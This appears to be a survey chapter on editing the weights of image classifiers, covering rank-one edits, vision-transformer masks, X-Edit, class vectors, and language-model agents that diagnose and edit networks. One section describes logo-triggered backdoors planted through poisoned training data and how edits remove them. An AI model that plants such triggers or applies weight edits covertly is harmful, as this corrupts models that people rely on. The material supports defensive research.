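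Suppose wooden wheels make the network misclassify 50 vehicles. If 35 are still wrong after the edit, it has corrected 30% of the errors, so its score is 30%. If 60 are wrong, its score is −20%. Santurkar and colleagues also rejected settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by more than 0.25 percentage points, or 125 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs.

Both editing and fine-tuning corrected many errors on the class that supplied the exemplars. Editing often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points, even with three exemplars, and it worked for textures that the exemplars didn't contain. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in other classes than it fixed. Using more exemplars or accepting a larger loss of ordinary accuracy didn't solve this and often made it worse.

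The edits worked even better without the mask, when the program matched keys and values over the whole picture. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the unchanged areas help limit changes to the weights, because the network must keep producing its old values there. The user must still know which part of the picture to repaint, but the edit doesn't need an exact outline.

### How fair the comparison was

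These results support the claim that an edit can generalise to classes that were not used to make it. They are weaker evidence that editing is better than training on data, because the fine-tuning pictures all came from one class and had the same label, which left little chance of generalising. A network trained on three snowy pictures labelled "police van" can lower the loss by learning to predict "police van" whenever there is snow. CLIP's confusion of the vase with a teapot looks like an example of this. A user who repairs a model with data would normally include several classes, as Gao and colleagues did with AdaVision.

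The comparison also changed two things at once. Fine-tuning trained the network towards a label and let the weights move freely, whereas editing matched the network's response to the original picture and allowed only a rank-one change. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested these differences separately, using 136 similar tasks built from 17 concepts and eight styles. They included fine-tuning methods that, like editing, match the response to the original picture. They also tried a simpler edit that keeps the change low-rank but lets gradient descent choose the direction, without using C.

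Brown and colleagues concluded that much of the original method's benefit comes from the low rank alone. C may still help, because the simpler edit held up less well when they blurred or otherwise degraded the edited pictures. However, their version of the original method subtracted the average from the keys before computing C. Bau's and Santurkar's programs don't do this, and Brown and colleagues hadn't yet checked how much it mattered.

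Their exemplars came from every class in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these methods would generalise to new classes. Brown and colleagues call this an open question for the simpler edit. It is also open for fine-tuning that matches responses instead of labels, which would be the fairest comparison for Santurkar's method.

In the large test, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and training settings for each concept and style that worked best on 30% of the repainted pictures, which included other classes. They did the same for fine-tuning, so this doesn't bias the comparison between the two methods. But a user with one exemplar couldn't choose settings this way, and anyone who had repainted pictures from many classes could simply train on them. The snow and iPod tests are more realistic in this respect, because Santurkar and colleagues reused settings that had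 done well in the large test and didn't tune them on the new photographs.

The method also relies on a person to decide that snow is the problem, choose road as the replacement and make the altered picture. If the real cause is the angle of the vans or the dim winter light, the edit will fix the wrong thing.

### Editing out planted and accidental cues

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies rank-one editing to faults that entered a network during training. One such fault is a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding a logo to some training pictures and giving them a false label. The network then gives that label to any picture with the logo. The exemplar consists of a picture with the logo and a copy with the logo removed.

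They argue that no single layer is always the best one to edit. Their program compares the network's responses to the two pictures, estimates which layer it should edit to reduce the difference most, edits that layer and repeats. The table compares this method with editing or fine-tuning only the last convolutional layer. "Attack success" is how often the logo still produces the attacker's label.

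| Repair | Cleaned pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Editing the final layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Editing chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
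| Editing chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Editing with a single cleaned picture disabled most of the attack, and editing did much better than fine-tuning on 20. But the one-picture edit of chosen layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.3 points, about nine times the loss that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. A logo is also an unusually easy target, because it looks nearly the same in every picture.

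The test on skin photographs is closer to ordinary use. In a standard collection, some pictures of harmless growths also show coloured patches, and a network had learned to rely on the patches. It recognised 87.5% of the harmless growths with a patch but only 61.5% of those without. For the edit, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues took ten pictures and covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same picture. Accuracy with patches then fell to 62.5% and accuracy without them barely changed, at 61%, so the network had nearly stopped using the patches. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned pictures left a gap of 11.5 points between the two groups and lowered accuracy without patches to 53%. Neither repair made the network better at recognising growths without patches.

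Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also argue that editing suits these faults better than it suits new conditions such as snow. The network has already trained on the logo, so the logo's key is among those that make up C. A key from a new condition may have a part that no old key shares, and they say this part disrupts what the network has stored. In the linear case, the algebra supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the toy keys had a third number that was 0 in every old key and 1 for snowy roads. The edit could use that number alone and leave every old value unchanged. The risk would be to pictures that C doesn't cover, since nothing in C would limit the edit's effect on them.

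*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits only one weight. It treats a misleading cue as if it were its own class, then finds and changes the weight that contributes most to the network's response to that cue.

### Altered pictures on both sides

Direct editing needs far fewer pictures than repair with data, but it still uses altered ones. The snowy road under the police van was a montage, and the large test consisted entirely of repainted photographs. Santurkar and colleagues removed combinations where repainting would make the class unrecognizable. If a program repaints a poodle's fur, for example, even a person may be unable to tell the breed.

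They also used the repainting program to look for rules worth editing. If accuracy on a class falls when the program repaints a concept, the network depends on that concept. VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25% when the grass changed, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. It relied on a dress to recognise a groom, and on a person to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers often hold in photographs. This is a counterfactual search like those that steer a generator, except that the user can name the concept in advance and the program changes it in every picture where it appears.

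## Editing vision transformers: which weights to change

Rank-one editing requires the user to know which concept to change, but often the user has only a misclassified picture and its correct label, such as a photograph of a volleyball that the classifier labels as a basketball. Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, and rank-one editing works less well on them.

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang and colleagues start from a single misclassified picture and its label. Their method first selects the weights to change, then updates them by ordinary gradient descent.

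### Where to look

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one extra token, the class token, which gathers information for the final prediction. In ViT-B/16, the main network in these tests, the tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention module, which lets every token take in information from the others, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token z separately:

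FFN(z) = GELU(zW + b)W′ + b′.

W and W′ are tables of weights, b and b′ are lists of constants, and GELU is a function that suppresses negative numbers. In ViT-B/16, W expands a token from 768 numbers to 3,072, and W′ reduces it back to 768.

To narrow the search, Yang and colleagues used 100 photographs of volleyballs that the network classified as basketballs. They fine-tuned three neighbouring blocks at a time, changing either the feed-forward networks or the attention modules. Changing the attention modules disturbed too many other predictions. The feed-forward networks in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality, so the method edits only those.

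In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) later found that attention modules influence a vision transformer's predictions more than feed-forward networks do. Their method finds the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, that contribute most to a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier methods. The two findings are compatible. A part that strongly influences one prediction probably influences many others, so fine-tuning a whole attention module could do a lot of damage, while removing a few features from it might not.

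### Learning a mask

The three feed-forward networks hold about 14 million weights, a sixth of the total, which is still a lot to adjust for one picture. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose which of them to change. It takes the class token that the classifier computed for the failing picture and outputs a mask, a list of on-off switches. Weights whose switch is off stay fixed. The mask has one switch for each of the 3,072 middle positions in each of the six tables, or 18,432 in all.

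Training the hypernetwork takes many examples of mistakes, so Yang and colleagues make artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another. They paste patches between 48 and 128 pixels wide onto photographs 224 pixels wide. The patch usually shifts the classifier's probabilities, and the practice edit is meant to restore the ones it gave for the intact photograph, so nobody has to label the images.

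Each round of training has two steps. The program first fine-tunes the switched-on weights for five steps, to bring the prediction for the patched picture closer to the original one. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce

remaining difference + λ × number of switches that are on.

The difference is calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so during training a steep S-shaped curve gives each switch a value between 0 and 1. Training takes about nine hours on one chip, and the hypernetwork can then be used for every edit to that classifier.

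To repair a real mistake, the hypernetwork produces a mask for the failing picture, and gradient descent adjusts the weights the mask selects until the network gives the correct label. The user can raise the threshold to select fewer weights. Training includes no check of the effect on unrelated pictures, so locality depends on changing few weights.

### Scoring an edit

Yang and colleagues test each edit separately, always starting from the original network f. Write f_x′ for the network after an edit on picture x′, and y for the correct label of picture x. E is the set of all pictures used for edits, S is a group of pictures with the same fault, and L is a set of unrelated pictures. The symbol 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The three rates are

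success = (1/|E|) Σ_{x∈E} 1[ f_x(x) = y ],

generalisation = 1/(|S|(|S| − 1)) Σ_{x′∈S} Σ_{x∈S, x≠x′} 1[ f_x′(x) = y ],

locality = 1/(|E||L|) Σ_{x′∈E} Σ_{x∈L} 1[ f_x′(x) = f(x) ].

The success rate measures reliability. Generalisation is measured within groups of misclassified pictures. The benchmark has 123 misclassified volleyballs, for example, which give 123 edits, each tested on the other 122 pictures. The final figure is an average over all groups. Yang and colleagues define locality as unchanged predictions, but their printed formula uses the correct label, y, in place of the original network's prediction, f(x). The two versions agree wherever the original network was right.

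To build the benchmark, the researchers ran two classifiers, the network to be edited and a stronger one, on photographs from Flickr. They kept the photographs for which the two predicted classes were furthest apart in WordNet. The stronger network suggested the correct labels, and two of the researchers checked them. The benchmark has 2,354 photographs in 16 groups. The photographs in each group share a correct label and a wrong prediction, such as jeeps classified as half-tracks or manhole covers classified as doormats.

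Some of these mistakes are debatable. Five of the groups are cheeseburgers classified as "plate", umbrellas as "restaurant", balloons as "toyshop", bananas as "grocery store" and fountains as "lakeside". These groups make up about a fifth of the photographs, and many of the pictures may well match both labels. For those pictures, an edit would change the network's output from one correct label to another.

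The benchmark also has 860 oil paintings from a text-to-image generator, covering 22 classes, and 1,092 pictures of objects under stage light, covering 32 classes. These two groups are a harder test of generalisation, because an edit made with an oil painting of a stingray also has to help with an oil painting of a wine bottle. In the volleyball group, by contrast, an edit can score well just by making the network favour "volleyball" over "basketball".

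To test locality, Yang and colleagues chose 2,071 pictures close to the original network's decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can alter the prediction. Most ordinary test pictures are too easy to show the effect of such a change. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this set has only about two pictures per class. If an edit made the network call every basketball a volleyball, the locality rate would hardly fall. Gao and colleagues' check on the classes most at risk from their repair was better suited to finding this kind of damage.

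### How the stage-light pictures were made

The stage-light pictures come from *PUG*, for which Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) rendered pictures from three-dimensional models with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Yang and colleagues mistakenly describe PUG as a text-to-image generator with the label written in the prompt. PUG's ImageNet set contains 88,328 pictures of 724 objects and varies one factor at a time, including seven settings for the light. The 1,092 stage-light pictures could be 156 of these objects under seven lights each.

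A rendering program draws the object that the user selected, whereas a text-to-image generator may leave it out. The remaining risk to validity is that the lighting makes the object hard to recognise. In *PUG*'s lighting test, a vision transformer that scored 84.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored only 4.1%, and the best of 11 networks scored 19.1%. The two researchers who checked the labels could presumably recognise the objects, but they knew what each picture was supposed to show.

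### What the edits achieved

Nearly every method corrected the picture used for the edit close to 100% of the time, but the methods differed in how they affected other pictures. Yang and colleagues report these results as curves, which the table describes in words.

| Method | What it changes | Generalisation and locality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights in feed-forward networks 8 to 10 | Generalises more than the masked edits but disturbs more predictions |
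| LoRA | Adds low-rank changes to every attention module | Good locality, weak generalisation |
| ROME | One table in the last feed-forward network, by rank-one editing | Transfers poorly from language models to vision transformers |
| MEND | The last three feed-forward networks, using changes computed by a trained network | Poor locality after edits on photographs, weak generalisation on the synthetic pictures |
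| Learned mask | Selected weights in feed-forward networks 8 to 10 | Best combination of the two |

Even with the learned mask, there is a trade-off between locality and generalisation. When Yang and colleagues reduced the share of the network's weights that could change from 12.4% to 0.83%, locality improved but generalisation got worse. At each level of locality, their method generalised better than the alternatives.

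Part of its advantage may come from the choice of blocks. Yang and colleagues selected blocks 8 to 10 using volleyball failures, which are also one of the benchmark's groups. LoRA, ROME and MEND edited other parts of the network. Fine-tuning used the same blocks, so that comparison is fairer.

They also replaced the learned masks with random ones that let the same number of weights change. The random masks did significantly worse only when less than 1.65% of the network's weights could change. Above that level, much of the benefit seems to come from changing only a few weights, regardless of which ones. This fits what Brown and colleagues found about low-rank edits in convolutional networks. The learned masks contain some information about the fault, since they overlapped much more for pictures from the same group than for pictures from different groups. Averaging the masks from two or three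 failing pictures also improved the results.

The trade-off appears in newer models too. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that methods that reliably made an edit still lost either generalisation or locality. One of them, GRACE, stores each edit separately and applies it only to inputs very close to the original example. It had almost perfect locality but hardly any generalisation, much like the lookup table that Sinitsin and colleagues describe.

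### Confining the edit to unused directions

Changing only a few weights makes side effects less likely but doesn't rule them out. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to rule some out mathematically, using a method first developed for training a network on one task after another. Their classifiers diagnose medical images, where a repair that causes new misdiagnoses could be dangerous.

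As in rank-one editing, a table of weights W turns each key k into a value Wk. Liu and colleagues record the class token's key for each of 500 training pictures that the network classifies correctly. They make these keys the columns of a table K. The edited weights W′ should give each key its old value, so that W′K = WK.

Suppose we have a table P that turns every stored key into zero, so PK = 0. Then we can write the edit as W′ = W + ΔP, and

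W′K = WK + Δ(PK) = WK,

whatever Δ is. The program can choose Δ freely to correct the mistake.

To find P, Liu and colleagues compute KKᵀ, which is the table C from rank-one editing, and its eigenvectors. These are directions u, each of length one, that the table only stretches by some factor λ. For each of them,

λ = uᵀKKᵀu = |Kᵀu|² = Σ (u·kᵢ)².

If λ is zero, every term in the sum is zero, so u is at right angles to every stored key. Liu and colleagues use all such directions as the columns of a matrix U and set P = UUᵀ. Since UᵀK = 0, PK is also zero. For numerical stability, they accept any direction with λ below 0.01, so the old values can still change slightly.

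For example, if each key has three numbers, for flat ground, whiteness and snow texture, and the stored keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then P sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third. An edit for a snowy road, (1, 1, 1), can then act only through the snow texture, so the values for both stored keys don't change. If the keys had only the first two numbers, the stored keys would span every direction, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible.

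The new value v for the failing picture comes from five steps of gradient descent on the layer's output. A formula then gives the Δ that comes closest to producing v while keeping the change small, with another term to protect earlier edits. For a single edit, it simplifies to

W′ = W + (v − Wk) aᵀ / (1 + |a|²), where a = Pk.

This is again a rank-one change. The list a is the part of the failing picture's key that no stored key uses, and the edit supplies a fraction |a|²/(1 + |a|²) of the missing correction. The fraction is 90% when |a|² is 9, and 50% for the snowy road, where |a|² is 1. If the failing picture's key lies entirely in directions that the stored keys use, the edit does nothing. The constraint that protects the old pictures therefore also makes mistakes on similar pictures harder to fix.

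Liu and colleagues use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They add noise to the misclassified picture's tokens, then restore one feed-forward network at a time to its noise-free output and measure how far the probability of the correct label recovers. They edit the three layers with the largest effect. But the classifier got this picture wrong even without the noise, so there may have been little probability to recover. Yang and colleagues also cite research on language models in which locating knowledge this way didn't reliably show where an edit would work.

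### What the guarantee leaves out

The equation W′K = WK covers only the 500 stored pictures. Another picture keeps its old value only if its key is a linear combination of their keys. In the toy example, a white wall with a trace of texture, (0, 1, 0.3), would get 30% of the change meant for the snowy road.

Even for the stored pictures, the equation doesn't guarantee the final prediction. K contains only the class tokens' keys, but the same weights also process the tokens for every square of the picture, so an edit can change their values. Attention in the next block then passes some of that change to the class token. The guarantee would hold for an edit to the last block, where no attention follows, or if K also contained the keys of all the other tokens.

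Liu and colleagues edited the networks to correct errors from a separate validation set, then measured accuracy on new test pictures to see how much damage remained. Each cell in the table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the number of errors corrected. Fine-tuning used only the failing pictures, while retraining also used the entire original training set.

| Task and number of test pictures | Fine-tuning | Learned mask | X-Edit | Retraining |
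|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 3,421 | −0.94, 14 of 14 | −3.27, 12 of 14 | −0.36, 14 of 14 | −0.29, 14 of 14 |
| Skin, 2,005 | −4.04, 93 of 93 | −28.38, 77 of 93 | −1.00, 92 of 93 | −0.30, 93 of 93 |
| Organs, 17,778 | −0.03, 3 of 3 | +0.06, 3 of 3 | +0.23, 3 of 3 | +0.03, 3 of 3 |
| Retina, 400 | −3.50, 38 of 38 | −9.25, 27 of 38 | −0.50, 38 of 38 | +1.50, 38 of 38 |
| Liver fibrosis, first task, 141 | −29.79, 11 of 11 | −33.33, 6 of 11 | −5.68, 11 of 11 | −11.35, 10 of 11 |
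| Liver fibrosis, second task, 141 | −56.74, 8 of 8 | 0.00, 1 of 8 | −4.25, 8 of 8 | −1.42, 4 of 8 |

X-Edit did far less damage than fine-tuning on only the failing pictures. It usually took about a second or less per picture and needed only the table KKᵀ, so a hospital could edit the network without keeping the original images. Retraining preserved accuracy better on images of blood cells, skin and retinas, but on the organ images it took four minutes per corrected picture.

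The learned mask did badly in this test, which involved correcting up to 93 mistakes in the same network. Yang and colleagues designed it to correct one mistake at a time, so their own benchmark is a fairer test.

X-Edit still lowered test accuracy on five of the six tasks. On the first liver task, it corrected 11 known errors but made about eight more errors than before on the 141 new pictures. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether an edit helps with other patients whose scans show the same fault, and a lookup table would get a perfect score on the test they did run. The results are evidence of reliability and fairly good locality, but they don't show whether the edits generalise.

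### Moving a whole class

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, correct a whole class instead of a single picture. They work with the features f(x) that the classifier's head uses. The Class Vector κ_c records how far training moved the average features of class c:

κ_c = average of f_trained(x) − average of f_before(x), over pictures x of class c.

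Adding or subtracting such vectors gives an edit z. To make the network forget a class, Kim and Do use z = −1.5κ_c, which more than reverses what training did for that class. To remove the effect of snow on, say, school buses, they use

z = −(κ_snowy bus − κ_bus).

If snow makes little difference to the features before training, z is roughly the average features of ordinary buses minus those of snowy ones. Adding z to the features of a snowy bus brings them close to those of ordinary buses.

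There are two ways to apply z. The first leaves the weights alone and adds z to a picture's features just before the head, but only if those features are similar enough to the class average. The second makes the change permanent by training a few weights in the last block until pictures of the class produce the shifted features. Making the model forget a class this way took less than 1.5 seconds and involved training fewer than 1,500 weights.

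Kim and Do also give a reason to expect few side effects. They assume the class averages start at almost the same point, and that training moves them apart evenly around a centre that hardly shifts. With k classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these movements is then −1/(k − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.02 for 47. A cosine near zero means the movements are almost at right angles, so moving one class has little effect along the direction of another. The values measured on five tasks were within 0.01 of the prediction.

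This argument is about averages, and Kim and Do acknowledge that its assumptions may fail when the images within a class vary a lot or some kinds are rare. Failure modes often occur under these conditions. The argument also doesn't cover the permanent version of the edit, where other classes share the retrained weights.

In the forgetting test, side effects were small. On handwritten digits, the permanent edit reduced accuracy on the unwanted digit from 99.9% to zero and on the others from 99.8% to 96.2%. Applying z without changing the weights kept the others at 99.7%. The permanent edit worked less well on satellite photographs of 45 kinds of scene, leaving 10% accuracy on the unwanted class and lowering accuracy on the rest from 96.8% to 90.7%.

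For actual repairs, Kim and Do reused the snow and iPod photographs from Santurkar and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy of three vision transformers before and after the permanent edit. "Direct matching" trains the network to give each altered picture the features of a clean one, without using Class Vectors.

| Test and network | Before | Direct matching | Class Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
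| Snow, ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Snow, ViT-B/32 | 53.4% | 73.9% | 76.2% |
| Snow, ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| iPod label, ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| iPod label, ViT-B/32 | 76.7% | 91.1% | 99.0% |
| iPod label, ViT-L/14 | 38.9% | 87.8% | 93.3% |

The repairs clearly helped, and random vectors of the same length made the networks worse on snow, so the vector's direction matters. It is less clear that Class Vectors improve on direct matching. The snow test had 20 photographs in each of seven classes, and the edit used five from each. On the remaining 105 or so, the two methods differ by one to four photographs. Retraining on the snowy photographs matched Class Vectors once more than about 35% of them were available.

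Kim and Do's tests also require less generalisation than those of Santurkar and colleagues, who edited with a police van and tested on other vehicles. Kim and Do edited with snowy photographs from every class they tested. Their iPod pictures were rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of a few originals, so the test pictures closely resembled the four used for the edit. For both repairs, they report accuracy only on the affected pictures, which doesn't show whether predictions on ordinary photographs changed.

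## Letting a language model diagnose and edit the weights

The editing methods described so far follow procedures their designers worked out in advance. In November 2026, researchers began giving this work to general-purpose language models. The language model runs as an agent that reads parts of the network, tests it on some inputs, decides what is wrong and writes new values into the weights without gradient descent. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) named the practice and gave the first demonstrations.

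The main example was a small language model that often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a direction in the model's internal numbers that was associated with the repetition and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. The model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit removed an obstacle and didn't add mathematical ability. A second small model rarely got stuck repeating itself, and Astra could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

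Astra spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, formulated this choice as a standard optimisation problem that takes a few minutes to solve. Given the direction Astra had found, this method produced an edit that scored 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own, and changed an eighth as many weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an agent may find a successful edit by searching rather than by understanding the network. Judging an agent therefore requires comparing it with a simple script on the same task.

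### Editing on request

Ropinski and Kranz had five language models edit image classifiers. They used three kinds of request:

- **Relabel a concept:** move one kind of picture to another class, such as a bird species from "landbird" to "waterbird".
- **Fix a confusion:** stop the classifier from mistaking one class for another.
- **Fix a subgroup:** correct the classifier's mistakes on one class in one style, such as sketches.

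Each relabelling request came with five support images and each fix request with eight, all labelled with the class they should get after the edit. Another 64 reference images were labelled with the classifier's current predictions, which were supposed to stay the same. The agent never saw the images. It could only query how the network responded to them, for example which features contributed most to the gap between two classes.

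The agent had 20 test runs, 30 reads of up to 512 numbers each and eight edits of up to 65,536 weights each. It could undo an edit, but that edit still counted toward the eight. The five models made more than 2,600 scored attempts. The main comparison uses 292 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 308 by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These attempts typically took about three minutes each.

Ropinski and Kranz scored each attempt on new pictures:

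net score = success − side effect.

For relabelling, success is the share of the concept's pictures that get the new class, and the side effect is the share of all other pictures whose prediction changes. For the fixes, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of correct predictions elsewhere that become wrong.

A net score can be high even when an edit changes many predictions it should have left alone, because the score compares percentages of two groups of very different sizes. On one set of bird classifiers, Opus moved 73% of the target species' pictures and changed 10.7% of the other predictions, for a net score of about 0.62. If the species made up 30 of 6,000 test pictures, Opus would have moved about 22 pictures as requested and changed the predictions for about 640 others.

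### Training a classifier for later edits

In a pilot study, Opus edited the classifier's head more than 90% of the time. It mostly changed the weights for the old and new classes at the few features that best distinguished the support images from the reference images. Ropinski and Kranz designed Edit-Ready Training (ERT), which rehearses such edits.

Suppose the request is to move a concept from class y to class t. ERT computes the average features of the support images, μ_S, and of the reference images, μ_R. It then makes a list d, with a 1 for each of the eight features where μ_S exceeds μ_R the most and a 0 for all the others. The edit changes two rows of the head:

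w_t becomes w_t + βd, and w_y becomes w_y − βd.

For a picture with features f(x), this raises the score for t by β d·f(x) and lowers the score for y by the same amount. The step size β is just large enough to put t ahead of y by 1 on the average support image. If y was ahead by m before the edit, then

β = (m + 1) / (2 d·μ_S).

For example, if y leads by 3 and the eight features add up to 4 on average, β is 4/8 = 0.5. The score for t rises by 2 and the score for y falls by 2, so t now leads by 1. On an unrelated picture where the eight features add up to only 0.4, each score moves by 0.2.

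ERT also rehearses a second rule, which uses all the features and sets d to μ_S − μ_R, scaled to length one. The program first removes every class's dependence on d, which changes every row of the head. It then adds βd to the row for t and subtracts it from the row for y.

In each training step, the program makes a few temporary edits of this kind and adds two terms to the usual loss. One is small if other pictures of the concept also move to class t, and the other is small if predictions for other concepts stay the same. Gradient descent then adjusts all the original weights, including the backbone, and the program discards the temporary edits. This is meant to give each concept a few distinctive features, so that a small edit to the head affects little else. Ropinski and Kranz did not use the concepts that the agents would later relabel in these temporary edits.

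The table shows the average net score over nine combinations of task, dataset and network. Label smoothing trains a network to make less confident predictions. Editable Neural Networks, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, trains a network so that it can be corrected with gradient steps instead of direct edits.

| Training method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 |
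| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 |

ERT's lead over Editable Neural Networks is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage over standard training came mostly from the hardest cases. ERT raised Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.76 with a vision transformer on the bird pictures, but made almost no difference on average across four easier combinations. To use ERT on a classifier already in use, the owner would have to retrain it, and could add pictures of the failure to the training data at the same time.

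### What the agents changed

Nearly all the edits were to the head. Astra changed the head's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and the backbone's only 4 times. Opus changed the head's weights in 296 of 308 attempts and the backbone's only 14 times. Opus's edits to the head were mostly rank-one changes to the rows for the two classes, close to what a formula would produce from the same images.

A script can do some of the agents' work. Ropinski and Kranz had used six scripted edits to choose which training methods to compare. On relabelling with a standard ResNet-18, the scripts' average score was between 0.36 and 0.39 for both birds and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. The two agents scored only slightly higher for birds, at 0.40 and 0.41, but reached 0.64 and 0.68 for CIFAR-100. The best script may have come closer to the agents than the average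 did.

After the last edit, accuracy on the full test set was on average 3 to 4 points lower than before. Only a small part of this loss is an artefact of how Ropinski and Kranz measured accuracy. They used the original labels, so a picture that the agent successfully moves to a new class counts as an error. Each narrow class in CIFAR-100 supplies 1% of the test pictures, so relabelling one can lower accuracy by at most one point this way, but Opus's relabelling edits there lowered it by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

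The fixes have no such artefact, since each corrected mistake raises accuracy. Opus's confusion fixes still lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and its subgroup fixes by 3.4 to 7.2 points. Opus's first edit lowered accuracy by about ten points on average, and its later edits recovered more than half of that.

### Finding a fault that nobody has named

Ropinski and Kranz told the agent which predictions to change, whereas Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, asked an agent to find out whether anything was wrong with a vision model. They studied faults introduced when engineers move a model into a new system. For example, the system may deliver the colour channels in the wrong order, or a conversion program may store some of the weights back to front. The model still runs and gives plausible answers, but it makes more mistakes.

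The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, received the weights, a few hundred images from the new system and 50 test runs. In all but the first round, Li and colleagues told it that there might be no fault. The 183 runs covered two classifiers (a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16), an object detector and a segmentation model. They counted a model as repaired if it regained at least 80% of the performance it had lost.

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly named the fault and its location, 8 of the 25 where its diagnosis was partly right, and none of the 13 where it was wrong. Diagnosis was evidently the hard part, because most of these faults have an exact inverse that is easy to compute once the fault is identified.

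Suppose that the new system delivers negatives, so the network receives x′ = 1 − x instead of each pixel value x. A unit in the first layer used to compute w·x + b. Since x = 1 − x′,

w·x + b = −w·x′ + (b + the sum of the weights in w).

The agent can therefore reverse the sign of the weights and add their original sum to the constant b. The network then responds to the negative as it used to respond to the original, although in a convolutional network there are small differences at the edges of the picture.

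To find the fault, the agent often used stored statistics. A ResNet-50 stores the average and spread that each feature had during training, and the fault is probably in the first layer where the measured values differ from the stored ones. ViT-B/16 stores no comparable statistics. In a test on 12 faulty copies of it, the agent repaired four and declared four others sound. When Li and colleagues supplied the statistics, it repaired eight and declared none sound.

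The clue in the object detector was subtler. Li and colleagues had added 6 to its constant for "background", which made it miss objects. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a class's constant is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The probabilities add up to one, so these gradients add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore doesn't change the sum of the constants, which usually starts near zero. Two of the three agents noticed that the sum was 6.03 and that all of it came from the background class. They subtracted it from that class's constant without using any labels.

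### Agent or script

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a script that tries a list of possible faults. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty versions of the segmentation model and the detector, while the agent repaired 33. So an agent adds little once engineers know which faults to expect.

They then planted five new kinds of fault in the segmentation model, such as swapped pairs of classes in the last layer or reversed signs on a layer's weights. The agent repaired all 15 models, and the script repaired four. Li and colleagues chose these faults because the script didn't cover them, and they acknowledge that five more tests would have let the script match the agent. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to think of those tests beforehand.

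A comparison of this kind would also be useful for other claims. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used noise to overwrite eight rows of weights in a copy of a language model, and the model largely repaired the copy. In the vision models, a script that sets rows of unusual size to zero recovered at least 94% of the performance lost to similar damage.

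Li and colleagues did not test the agent on classifiers with unfamiliar faults. The agent repaired 41 of 42 classifiers when it was told that they had a fault, and 14 of 24 when it wasn't. The second group was also harder to repair, because some faults lowered accuracy by only one to five points and some classifiers had two faults. When there were two, the agent tended to stop after fixing the larger one.

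Fine-tuning on 500 labelled photographs usually did much worse than the agent, and it lowered the accuracy of sound classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. This is weak evidence against repair with data, because 500 photographs can cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning also has to relearn from examples what a single change of sign or order would restore.

### Bugs that hide one another

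*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) made the diagnosis harder. An agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks, 13 of them image classifiers. The bugs rearrange the weights or reverse their signs without deleting anything. In a small example with handwritten digits, one bug mirrors the patterns that six units respond to, and another sends those units' outputs to the wrong places in the next layer.

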